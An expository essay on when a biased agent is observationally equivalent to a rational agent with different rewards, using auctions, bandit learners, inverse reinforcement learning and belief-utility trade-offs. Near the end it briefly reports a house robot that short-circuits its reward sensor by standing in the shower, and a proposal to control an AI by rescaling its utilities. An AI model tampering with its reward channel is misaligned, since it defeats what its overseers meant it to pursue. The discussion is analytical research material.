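# When a biased agent behaves exactly like a rational agent with a different reward

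## What does it mean for a biased agent and a rational agent to be observationally equivalent?

Two models of an agent are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probability to everything an observer can see, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. Economists and computer scientists face this problem when they try to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who keeps choosing an option may value it highly or may be mistaken about how good it is, and in some cases both explanations predict the same choices. An observer then cannot distinguish a rational agent with unusual wants from a biased agent with ordinary ones, although anyone hoping to help them should treat them differently.

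*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a person bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the person has no reason to bid anything other than what the chocolate is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). Suppose the bidder prefers milk and suffers from anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number heard just before. Hearing 60 raises their bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10.

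Now take a bidder who has no bias at all and simply enjoys naming prices close to numbers heard recently. Armstrong sets that enjoyment at €10, and the bids come out the same. (This is a stipulation. A real bidder would have to weigh the fun against the risk of overpaying, but one can always write down a taste that produces the right bids.) He also adds a bidder with more bias, for whom the word "sweet" adds €10 to any bid and the word "sour" takes €10 off. If that bidder is anchored as well, and really prefers dark chocolate, the bids match again:

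| Number and description | Anchored, prefers milk | Unbiased, prefers milk, enjoys naming nearby numbers | Anchored and swayed by words, prefers dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet | 40 + 10 = €50 | 40 + 10 = €50 | 30 + 10 + 10 = €50 |
| 0, sweet | 40 − 10 = €30 | 40 − 10 = €30 | 30 + 10 − 10 = €30 |
| 60, sour | 30 + 10 = €40 | 30 + 10 = €40 | 40 − 10 + 10 = €40 |
| 0, sour | 30 − 10 = €20 | 30 − 10 = €20 | 40 − 10 − 10 = €20 |

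Armstrong finds six such pairings of bias and preference when he allows that a person might truly enjoy chocolate more if somebody calls it sweet. Picking one of the six takes about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6), and the bids provide none of it.

Anchoring and a preference can produce the same prices, even though most people have no doubt that anchoring is a bias. A related post, *Three anchorings*, describes an experiment in which people consider the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that much for some chocolates, and then name the price they would actually pay. The digits influence the price, but hardly anybody argues that people really value naming prices near numbers they have just heard. If the price changes because one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, nearly everybody calls that a preference. A rude vendor's effect on the price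 falls somewhere in between. In *anchoring vs taste a model*, an agent offers £1 for a bar after one film scene and £3 after another. The offers are the same whether the scenes show a wheel landing on £0.01 and £100 or a bar without and with nuts.

So the confidence that this is a bias comes from something other than the prices. Chapman and Johnson (2002) focus on uninformative anchors, whose influence they regard as clearly a bias, and they rely on respondents' own reports about the number's relevance. An observer who sees only bids doesn't have those reports.

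### Bandits and the agents that play them

The bidder in the auction already knows what chocolate is worth. An agent that has to learn what things are worth can make more interesting mistakes. The simplest model of such an agent is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") that each give a random reward with a mean it doesn't know. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a website picks a headline for each new visitor and gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about the headlines it doesn't show, so it has to use some visitors to try out headlines (exploration) before it can benefit from showing the one that seems best (exploitation).

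*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that illustrates most of the terms. The agent has played arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes respectively, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes.

The agent's beliefs before it sees any evidence are its prior, and its beliefs after updating on the evidence are its posterior. When rewards are 0 or 1, the agent updates by counting successes and failures. A prior that treats every success rate as equally likely adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. For arm 3, this gives a posterior based on 3 successes and 4 failures, with a mean of 3/7, or about 0.43, compared with a raw average of 0.40. The number of observations a prior counts for is its prior weight, written n₀, which is 2 here and large for a stubborn agent.

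In each round, a Thompson sampling agent draws one mean per arm from its posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. In the example, it plays arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 2 almost never, and arm 3 with probability 0.18. The probability that it plays an arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is the best one.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules don't choose at random. The agent plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes a version called UCB1, in which the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all rounds so far and n counts plays of that arm. After 2,005 rounds, arm 1 scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, arm 2 scores 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, and arm 3 scores 0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14. UCB1 therefore plays arm 3, and if that arm kept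 succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would stay with it until it had nearly 150 plays.

Regret measures such a rule's performance as the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If the true means are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the history above has an expected regret of 1,000 × 0.2 for arm 2 plus 5 × 0.2 for arm 3, or 201 successes. A good learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

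### Two ways for a learner to go wrong

A bandit player can go astray at the point where rewards come in, or in what it believed before any came in.

An agent with an additive perception bias records an option's reward as higher or lower than it was by a fixed amount. If arm k delivers r, the agent records r + bₖ and learns from that value as if it were the real reward. The agent still averages correctly and explores sensibly, but with b = 0.2 on an arm that delivers 0.5, its estimate settles at 0.7.

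Under a prior bias, the agent records every reward accurately but starts with an expectation that its earlier evidence does not support. For example, it might believe at first that an arm yields 0.7, with a prior weight of 20, when its evidence justifies no more than 0.5. It then updates correctly, so new observations gradually reduce the error. In both cases, the matching explanation for a rational agent is a reward shift, which is a fixed amount added to the value of one option to reflect what the agent wants.

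These biases are narrow. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list time-inconsistency, loss aversion, forgetfulness and limited planning among the ways people depart from rationality. Most of these cannot arise in a bandit, which has no map to plan over and no future state to misjudge. This simplicity mostly helps with the present question, because an odd choice must come from the player's wants, perception, beliefs or learning rule, and we can write down each of these and compute what follows. A method that claims to recover rewards from behaviour in general must also work in this simplest case, so a single failure here refutes the claim. Success generalises less well, because a method that exposes a bias in a two-armed bandit may be useless for somebody choosing a career.

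Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that people often face bandit problems in ordinary life, so the setting is less artificial than the casino story suggests. They add that inferring rewards is especially hard in these problems, because an agent that already plays the best arm every time reveals that the other arms are worse but not how much worse.

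### Inferring wants from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function, the numbers that measure how much it values each outcome, from its observed behaviour. This requires an assumption about how the agent's wants lead to actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical assumption, that the agent behaves optimally under its true reward. A common softer version is that the agent is noisily optimal, picking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. An action worth one unit more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely.

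Random mistakes average out over many choices but biases don't, so an observer who assumes all mistakes are random will read a repeated one as a strong preference. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore model the agent as a reward function and a planner, which maps what the agent wants to what it does, biases included. They prove that if the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can be paired with some planner to produce any behaviour.

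Even an unbiased agent can violate the near-optimality assumption while it is still learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot helping somebody organise a desk. The person is trying out arrangements, so a robot that assumes each one is a favourite will get the person's preferences wrong. In the formal model, a greedy learner always asks for the arm with the best record so far, and a helper always plays the arm the learner has asked for most. With positive probability, the pair permanently settle on an inferior arm, so their average loss per round does not shrink to zero. The same helper would do fine with a learner who already knew how good each arm was and only occasionally asked for the wrong one.

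### What equivalence requires, and of whom

Let a model M be a complete description of the situation: what the agent wants, how it perceives rewards, its prior, its learning rule and what the arms really pay. For any number of rounds T the model gives a probability to every possible sequence of choices a₁, …, a_T. Two models M and M′ are observationally equivalent, for an observer who sees only choices, if

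P_M(a₁, …, a_T) = P_M′(a₁, …, a_T) for every sequence and every T.

Observational equivalence requires more than agreement on how often the agent plays each arm. Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and two rounds. One model gives each of the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB a probability of 1/4, while the other gives AB and BA 1/2 each. In both models the agent plays each arm half the time in each round, yet observing AA once rules out the second model. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to any event. Here it is 1/2, which is the difference for the event that the agent plays the same arm twice. Equivalence means a distance of 0 at every T, so no rule for guessing which model is true can have an error rate below one half under both models.

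Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, use these distributions over action sequences to define when an observer can identify a biased user. Roughly, the user's type is identifiable if no biased model has the same distribution as any unbiased one. They prove that this condition fails for a simple kind of misperception, because every biased user has the same distribution as an unbiased user in a world with different payoffs.

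Whether two agents match depends on what the observer can see. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5, but the agent records each reward from B as 0.2 higher than it is. The agent comes to believe B's average is 0.7 and settles on B.

An observer who sees only actions can explain this by an unbiased agent in a world where B really does pay 0.7. Guo and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both study an observer in this position, as do Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Their example is someone who watches a friend play slot machines and tries to infer what the friend believes about them. They argue that the observer should try to infer the learner's beliefs, which may differ from the true means, because without further information these are the only reward-related quantities the learner's actions can reveal. Their method recovers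 the gaps in reward that the learner perceives between arms, and it needs a good estimate of how likely the learner is to pick each arm.

An observer who also sees payoffs knows that B's payoff is 0.5, so they can rule out the explanation that B's payoff is actually different. They now compare explanations by the probabilities each assigns to whole histories of choices and payoffs. Two explanations remain. Either the agent overestimates B's payoff by 0.2, or it estimates the payoff correctly and values B 0.2 more than the payoff alone warrants.

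An observer may also be able to change payoffs. In Biechy and colleagues' setup, the observer can set a chosen arm's payoff to zero, at a cost each time. For this observer, equivalent models must predict the same behavior under every available intervention. The two models of our agent may still be equivalent by this standard. If the observer cuts B's payoff to 0.3, the misreading agent comes to expect 0.5 from B, the agent with a fondness for B values it at 0.5, and both move to A. Biases that depend on what the agent already believes can react differently, which is why Biechy and colleagues consider interventions worth their cost.

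### When the ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the preference order, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as unproblematic. Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by convention. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to sum to one. Guo and colleagues observe that no natural learner reacts to a constant added to every arm, so they assume that the observer knows the best arm's mean reward.

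Rescaling rewards can still change how a learner behaves. If we multiply all the rewards in the three-armed example by ten but keep UCB1's bonus the same, arm 1 scores 6.12 and arm 3 scores 5.74, so the next choice changes. The best arm stays the same, so advice about which arm to play is still correct. Rescaling is harmless in the sense that it doesn't change what one should do for the agent, whether or not an observer could detect it.

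Adding a constant to only one arm can change which arm is better for the agent. In the example with A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, a helper choosing on the agent's behalf should pick A if the extra 0.2 on B is a misreading and B if it is a taste. Either mistake loses the agent 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds, and the agent's choices look the same in both cases. If A were worth 0.9, the helper should pick A under both explanations and could ignore the question. The ambiguity does harm only when the disputed amount is large enough to change which option is better. This also happens in the chocolate auction, where someone buying a present for the bidder should choose milk on the first two readings of the bids and dark on the third. On every reading, the wrong bar is worth €10 less to the bidder.

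## When is misperceiving a reward the same as wanting something else?

An agent that misreads an arm's rewards by a fixed amount makes the same choices as an agent that reads them correctly but values the arm that much more or less. This holds for any learning rule that uses only the rewards the agent records.

### Proving the additive case

Suppose arm k gives a payoff r. The misreading agent cares only about payoffs but records r + bₖ. The fond agent reads r correctly but values the play at r + bₖ, because it enjoys arm k for its own sake (or dislikes it, if bₖ is negative). Both agents learn from r + bₖ in the same way.

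To compare the two agents, we should give them the same randomness. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a device we can use for this, the reward tape. Each arm has a row of cells filled in advance with its rewards, and the j-th play of the arm gives the reward in the j-th cell. The rewards are independent draws, so drawing them in advance doesn't change any probabilities. We then give both agents the same tapes and, if their learning rule chooses at random, the same random numbers.

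1. Before round 1 both records are empty. The agents have the same prior, the same rule and the same random numbers, so they pick the same arm.
2. That arm pays both of them the same r. One agent misreads it as r + bₖ and the other values it at r + bₖ, so the same number goes into both records.
3. The records are still identical before round 2, so the agents again pick the same arm, and again they write down the same number.
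4. The same reasoning carries the match from each round to the next, up to any horizon T.

The agents therefore agree on every possible tape, and every sequence of choices has the same probability under both models. We can also write this as a formula. Let gₜ be the record before round t, π(k | g) the probability that the rule picks arm k given record g, and fₖ(r) the probability that arm k delivers r. Either agent ends up with the record (a₁, y₁), …, (a_T, y_T) with probability

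∏ₜ π(aₜ | gₜ) · f_{aₜ}(yₜ − b_{aₜ}).

The second factor is the probability that the arm's payoff plus the shift equals yₜ. Summing over all values of the y's gives the probability of the choices alone, which is again the same for both. The formula also fits an agent with no bias and no fondness in a world where arm k's payoff really is r + bₖ.

Suppose two arms have true means of 0.5 and 0.6, and a shift of +0.2 on the first makes the recorded means 0.7 and 0.6. The tape for arm 1 begins 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, and the tape for arm 2 begins 0.7, 0.5, 0.6. Both agents use UCB1 and start by playing each arm once. The table applies to both agents.

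| Round | Score of arm 1 | Score of arm 2 | Arm played | Payoff delivered | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 play | untried | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent with neither the bias nor the fondness would make the same first four choices on these tapes. By round 5 its averages would be 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so it would play arm 2. The shift therefore changes behaviour, and an observer who knew the tapes could notice the difference, but they couldn't tell whether the agent misreads arm 1 or likes it.

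In the long run both agents mostly play arm 1. The fond agent is right to do so, but the misreading agent loses 0.1 per round, and this difference matters for methods that try to learn rewards from learners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the actions of a learner whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. In a problem like this one, the observer can guess that the best action is whatever the learner did last. The paper proves that anyone following those guesses loses at most 1 plus the learner's own regret.

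That guarantee assumes that the learner receives its true reward. The misreading agent's regret grows slowly when measured in recorded rewards, and the guesses are excellent. But its regret in delivered payoffs is close to 100 after 1,000 rounds, so the guarantee permits a loss of about 100, as much as someone would lose by playing the wrong arm every round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more than finding the best action when the learner is known only to have vanishing regret. If our agent is misreading, even the guess about the best action is wrong.

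For noisily optimal learners, they also assume that the learner's total estimation error grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A permanent error of 0.2 adds up to 0.2T over T rounds, so a misreading agent violates this assumption as well. This doesn't make their theorems wrong, because they were meant for learners whose errors go away, and an additive perception bias is permanent.

### What the proof takes for granted

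The shift has to be a fixed amount for each arm. If it grew as the agent became more confident, we could still write down a matching preference, but the agent would have to like an arm more when it expected more from it. An ordinary reward function can't depend on the agent's expectations, so confirmation bias needs separate treatment.

The two agents also need the same prior over the recorded reward, so the fond agent must start out not knowing that it will enjoy arm 1 and find out by playing. People are sometimes in this position, for example with a food they have never tried, but often they already know what they like. An agent that knows about its fondness starts with a higher expectation for arm 1, so it may choose differently from the misreading agent in the first round.

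The two agents behave identically only if they use the same learning rule and that rule uses nothing but the record. If the misreading agent also counts its money at the end of each evening, it will find less than its record implies and may begin to distrust arm 1. The fond agent would find no discrepancy, because it never misread its winnings.

Finally, the observer must not have access to what the agent perceives. If the observer could ask each agent how much the machine had just paid after a payoff of 0.5, the misreading agent would say 0.7 and the fond one 0.5, assuming both answered honestly. Seeing only the payoffs doesn't help, since both agents receive the same payoffs from the same tapes.

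### A shift that every arm shares

Guo and colleagues claim that no natural learner reacts if it overrates every arm by the same amount c. This is true of UCB rules of the kind they study. Once the agent has tried each arm, every average is higher by c and the bonuses depend only on the numbers of plays, so c cancels when the agent compares scores. Untried arms don't change this, because UCB1 plays each arm once before comparing scores, and the version in Guo and colleagues gives untried arms an infinite bonus.

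A UCB agent therefore reacts only to differences between shifts. Overrating arm 1 by 0.2 leads to the same choices as underrating arm 2 by 0.2. An observer couldn't tell which arm the agent is wrong about, even if they knew that it had a bias and no unusual tastes.

Thompson sampling works differently if the rewards shift while the prior stays fixed. In the version that *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (2024) analyses, the agent starts with a normal prior for each arm, with mean 0 and variance 1. After n plays of an arm, with recorded rewards totalling S, the posterior for that arm has mean S/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The prior has weight 1, as if the agent had already seen one reward of 0 from each arm.

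Adding c to every reward adds nc to the sum, which raises the posterior mean by c · n/(n + 1). This is 0.8c for an arm with four plays, 0.5c for one play, and zero for an untried arm. A positive shift therefore makes untried arms look worse by comparison.

Suppose arm 1 has averaged 0.5 over four plays and arm 2 is untried. The agent draws from a distribution with mean 0.4 and variance 0.2 for arm 1, and mean 0 and variance 1 for arm 2, so it plays arm 2 with probability 0.36. If we add 1 to every reward, the mean for arm 1 becomes 1.2 and the probability of playing arm 2 drops to 0.14. Subtracting 1 from every reward raises that probability to 0.64.

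A little algebra shows what is going on. The shifted posterior mean is

(S + nc)/(n + 1) = c + (S − c)/(n + 1).

The c in front is the same for all arms, so it doesn't affect which draw is highest. The remaining term is the posterior mean of an agent that sees the original rewards but starts with a prior mean of −c. Overestimating every reward by c is therefore equivalent to starting with a more pessimistic prior about every arm. The effect fades as the plays accumulate, though it can take a while because the agent is slow to try the arms it is pessimistic about.

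The same result also holds without normal priors. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows it in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action and starts with estimates near zero. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A positive constant is equivalent to starting from lower estimates, which makes the learner stick to what it knows, while a negative one makes it explore. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, subtracting a constant helped the learner find the exit sooner, and it beat a standard method that adds a bonus for visiting rarely seen places.

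So an observer may be able to detect a common shift from a Thompson sampler's choices, but this doesn't help them tell whether the shift comes from bias or taste. An agent that overrates everything by c and an agent that gets an extra c of enjoyment from every play both satisfy the conditions of the proof, so they explore equally little.

### When rewards are only success or failure

An additive bias makes little sense when rewards are 0 or 1, because a learner that counts successes and failures cannot record a reward of 1.2. The agent can still mistake a failure for a success, or a success for a failure. Biechy and colleagues call this a static channel bias when the probabilities of these mistakes are fixed. The agent records a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v, so an accurate agent has u = 1 and v = 0.

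If arm k succeeds with probability μₖ, the agent records a success with probability

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ).

Their Theorem 4.3 compares this agent with an unbiased one in a world where arm k succeeds with probability νₖ. If both agents use Thompson sampling with the same prior, their action sequences have the same distribution at every horizon.

The proof is by induction on the recorded history. Suppose that before round t every history g has the same probability for both agents. Given g, they have the same posterior, so they pick arm k with the same probability π(k | g). The next recorded outcome is a success with probability νₖ for both agents, because the rational agent's arm succeeds at that rate and the biased agent's successes and errors combine to that rate. The probability of the longer history is the probability of g times π(k | g) times νₖ for a success or 1 − νₖ for a failure, and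 each factor is the same for both agents. The observer doesn't see the recorded outcomes, so the last step is to sum over them.

In one of their simulations, the four arms succeed with probabilities 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35, and the agent has u = 0.75 and v = 0.15. For the first arm this gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.27, and the others come to 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. The order of the arms is unchanged because νₖ equals v + (u − v)μₖ, which increases with μₖ whenever u is larger than v. But the gaps between arms shrink to 60% of their size (u − v = 0.60). The number of plays needed to tell two arms apart grows with one over the square of the gap, so the agent needs roughly 2.8 times as many plays to settle on arm 3. It does eventually settle on that arm, so in this example the bias only slows the agent down.

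With u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, the line slopes downwards. The same four arms then have recorded success rates of 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.625, and the agent ends up favouring arm 1, which is actually the worst. An observer would see the agent try the arms for a sensible period and then settle on a favourite.

The agents in Theorem 4.3 do badly because they treat their recorded rewards as the true ones. An agent that knew its own channel would avoid this mistake. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies learners that see deliberately scrambled feedback, for instance because users randomise their answers to protect their privacy. The recorded rate is the same linear function of the true rate, but the learner knows u and v. It can therefore convert a recorded rate of 0.51 back into the true rate, (0.51 − 0.15)/0.60 = 0.60, and it can correct for a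 downward slope just as well. The correction fails only when u = v, because the feedback then doesn't depend on the reward.

Biechy and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could distinguish biased from unbiased agents by their actions. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) on 10,000 action histories of each type, and also estimated the best possible rule. Accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003 for histories of 25 to 800 rounds, which is chance level. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 when given the histories as text.

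They then ran six configurations for 500 rounds each. The last two columns give the estimated total variation distance between summaries of the two agents' histories and the distance expected from sampling noise alone.

| Configuration | Arms | u, v | Slope (u − v) | Accuracy of boosted trees | Estimated distance | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
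| Sharp gap | 3 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.502 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Order-reversing | 3 | 0.30, 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Near-identity | 2 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.499 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Uninformative | 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Six arms | 6 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

In two of the six tests, base and near-identity, the difference would be significant if each were the only test (p = 0.040 and 0.010). Neither is significant after correcting for six tests. I wouldn't read much into the simulations, since the simulated agents satisfy the theorem's conditions by construction, which left no real difference for the classifiers to detect. The simulations check the proof and the code, but they don't show whether real people misperceive rewards in this way.

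### Which twin survives a look at the payoffs?

In Theorem 4.3, arm 3 succeeds 51% of the time for the unbiased agent and 60% of the time for the biased one. An observer who sees the payoffs can therefore tell the agents apart by counting how often arm 3 succeeds. Starting from even odds, it takes around 180 plays of arm 3 for the payoffs alone to favour the correct success rate by about 20 to 1. In the simulations, an observer who saw the rewards learned which agent it was watching, while one who saw only actions continued to give each agent a 50% probability.

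So the theorem is about confusing a bias with a different environment. To confuse a bias with a different preference, we need a twin that faces the same payoffs but values them differently. In the additive case, the fond agent is such a twin. For successes and failures, the twin could be a diner who wants to enjoy their meals, and who enjoys 75% of the well-cooked ones they get and 15% of the badly cooked ones. The diner learns from enjoyment just as the biased agent learns from its record, so the choices and payoffs together have the same distribution for both. Giving the twin a fixed value of 0.75 for every good meal and 0.15 for every bad one wouldn't work. The averages would be right, but the twin's experience would be less noisy than the biased agent's record, and it would learn at a different pace.

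In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme example. They consider agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one, such as a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. For any true reward r between 0 and 1 and any corruption, they replace r with 1 − r and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent then behaves exactly as before, although the true reward now ranks outcomes in the opposite order.

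For example, an agent that wants failures could misread outcomes so badly that it records 75% of successes as good outcomes, but only 15% of failures. All the agents below have recorded success rates of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36 on the four arms, so if they share a prior and learning rule, they have the same distribution of actions.

| Agent | Real success rates of the arms | Best arm for the agent | Do the payoffs rule it out? |
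|---|---|---|---|
| Wants successes, reads them correctly | 0.27, 0.45, 0.51, 0.36 | 3 | Yes |
| Wants successes, misreads some | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.35 | 3 | No |
| Wants enjoyment, which follows success only loosely | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.35 | 3 | No |
| Wants failures, misreads most | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.35 | 1 | No |

The last column is for an observer who sees the payoffs of an agent in the world with rates 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35. The regret is 0.4 per round if a helper plays arm 3 for an agent that wants failures, or arm 1 for an agent that wants successes. Tossing a coin between the two arms gives an average regret of 0.2 per round for either agent, and no other policy has a better worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

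Hardly anyone would believe that the agent wants failures. Everitt and colleagues conclude that we have to assume something about how observed and true rewards are related, and here a mild assumption is enough to rule that possibility out. We only need to assume that the agent is more likely to record an outcome as good when it wants that outcome than when it doesn't. Arm 3 is best under all the remaining candidates, so the helper doesn't need to know which one is right.

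But this only works if the agent misreads every arm in the same way. The proof of Theorem 4.3 treats each arm separately, so it also holds when the channel differs between arms. If the earlier means of 0.5 and 0.6 are success rates, and the agent reads arm 2 correctly but takes 40% of arm 1's failures for successes, its recorded rate for arm 1 is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as with the additive shift of 0.2. This agent satisfies the mild assumption on both arms but still ends up preferring the worse one. Its twin enjoys every success on either arm and 40% of the failures on arm 1, so arm 1 is better for the twin. Both agents receive the same payoffs, and a helper who sees every payoff still can't tell which arm to recommend.

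## When does a wrong prior act like a different reward, and for how long?

If an agent makes only one choice, overestimating an option's payoff by d has exactly the same effect as valuing that option d more. Suppose arm A pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5. The agent has good evidence for both figures but still expects 0.7 from B, so it plays B. An agent that correctly expects 0.5 from B but gets 0.2 of extra enjoyment from playing it also values B at 0.7 and makes the same choice. The equivalence holds for any rule that compares expected values. It also holds for Thompson sampling, because shifting a prior's mean by d without changing its shape shifts every draw by d.

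As an agent with a wrong prior keeps playing B, it gets evidence that corrects its expectations, but the same evidence wouldn't change how much a rational agent likes B. The two agents therefore tend to behave less alike over time. They can still match forever if the biased agent never tries B, or if we allow the rational agent to have more unusual preferences than a fixed liking for B.

### Trading beliefs for utilities

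A more general identity covers beliefs about anything. Let p(s) be the probability an agent gives to state s of the world, and u(a, s) the utility it gets from action a in that state. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, Σ p(s) u(a, s). Now take any other beliefs q that give every state a positive probability, and rescale the utilities:

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) · p(s)/q(s).

An agent with beliefs q and utilities u′ computes Σ q(s) u(a, s) p(s)/q(s). The q's cancel, so this agent assigns each action the same expected utility as the original agent does and makes the same choices.

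Suppose somebody thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. With the umbrella, their day is worth 6 in any weather. Without it, the day is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Somebody who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 would make the same choices if we multiplied the utilities in rain by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and those in dry weather by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| Belief in rain | Utilities | With umbrella (rain, dry) | Expected | Without umbrella (rain, dry) | Expected |
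|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Original | 6, 6 | 6 | 0, 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Original | 6, 6 | 6 | 0, 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Rescaled | 2.4, 9.6 | 6 | 0, 16 | 8 |

Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or they may think rain is as likely as not but care four times as much about what happens to them on dry days.

*Utility vs Probability*, a post about controlling AI systems, proposes changing an AI's utilities so that it acts as if some event were more likely, without giving it false beliefs. Doubling all its utilities in the worlds where the event happens changes its choices in the same way as doubling the odds of the event. A commenter asked how one method could be safer than the other if they always lead to the same actions, and the author didn't give a case where the actions differ.

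The post does include the condition that the agent can't affect the event. Suppose both people in the umbrella example already have their umbrellas with them and are offered control over the weather. The one with the original utilities gets 6 either way and doesn't care. The one with the rescaled utilities gets 2.4 in rain and 9.6 in dry weather, and would go to some trouble to keep it dry. Adding 7.2 to both of the second person's rainy-day utilities would hide this difference without changing whether that person takes an umbrella.

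### Why bets don't reveal beliefs

Economists know this identity as an obstacle to measuring what people believe, which they usually do by observing which bets people accept. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows how this method can fail, using a version of an example from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and might recover within a year. His wife would get more out of extra money if he recovered and they could spend it together.

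She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Let a dollar be worth γ₁ to her if he recovers and γ₂ if he doesn't. The policy then loses her 10,000γ₁ if he recovers and gains her 90,000γ₂ if he doesn't, so indifference means

P(recovers) · γ₁ = 9 · P(stays paralysed) · γ₂.

Suppose a wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that leaves her $9 better off if her sick husband doesn't recover and $1 worse off if he does. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her after a recovery, she thinks the chance is 75%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, tells the story with a wife who privately thinks the chance is only 10%. She would also be indifferent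 about this policy if a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery.

Economists usually get around this by assuming that utility is state-independent, meaning that money is worth the same whatever happens. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this assumption doesn't follow from Savage's axioms for rational choice and has no consequences for behaviour. Choices can show that some state-independent utility function fits a person, as it does for the wife if we put her belief at 90%, but not that it is the function she actually has. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it until something better came along.

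Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't avoid the problem. Under a binarised scoring rule, a person states a probability, and their chance of winning a fixed prize depends on that answer and on what happens. An honest answer gives them the best chance of winning. But *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) points out that choosing an answer is still choosing a bet. Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has an even chance, and the prize would be worth twice as much to her after a victory. Her best report is 2/3, and an observer who assumes state-independence (that the prize is worth the same to her whoever wins) will conclude that she is overoptimistic.

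Tsakas argues that an agent's actual beliefs matter because people often want to know them for purposes other than predicting the agent's choices. This is a reply to theorists who think it doesn't matter which beliefs and utilities are the true ones, because any pair that fits the choices will also predict the next ones. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants the expert's opinion to make their own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. A helper who chooses on an agent's behalf also needs to know the agent's beliefs to make that choice.

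### Rubin's result

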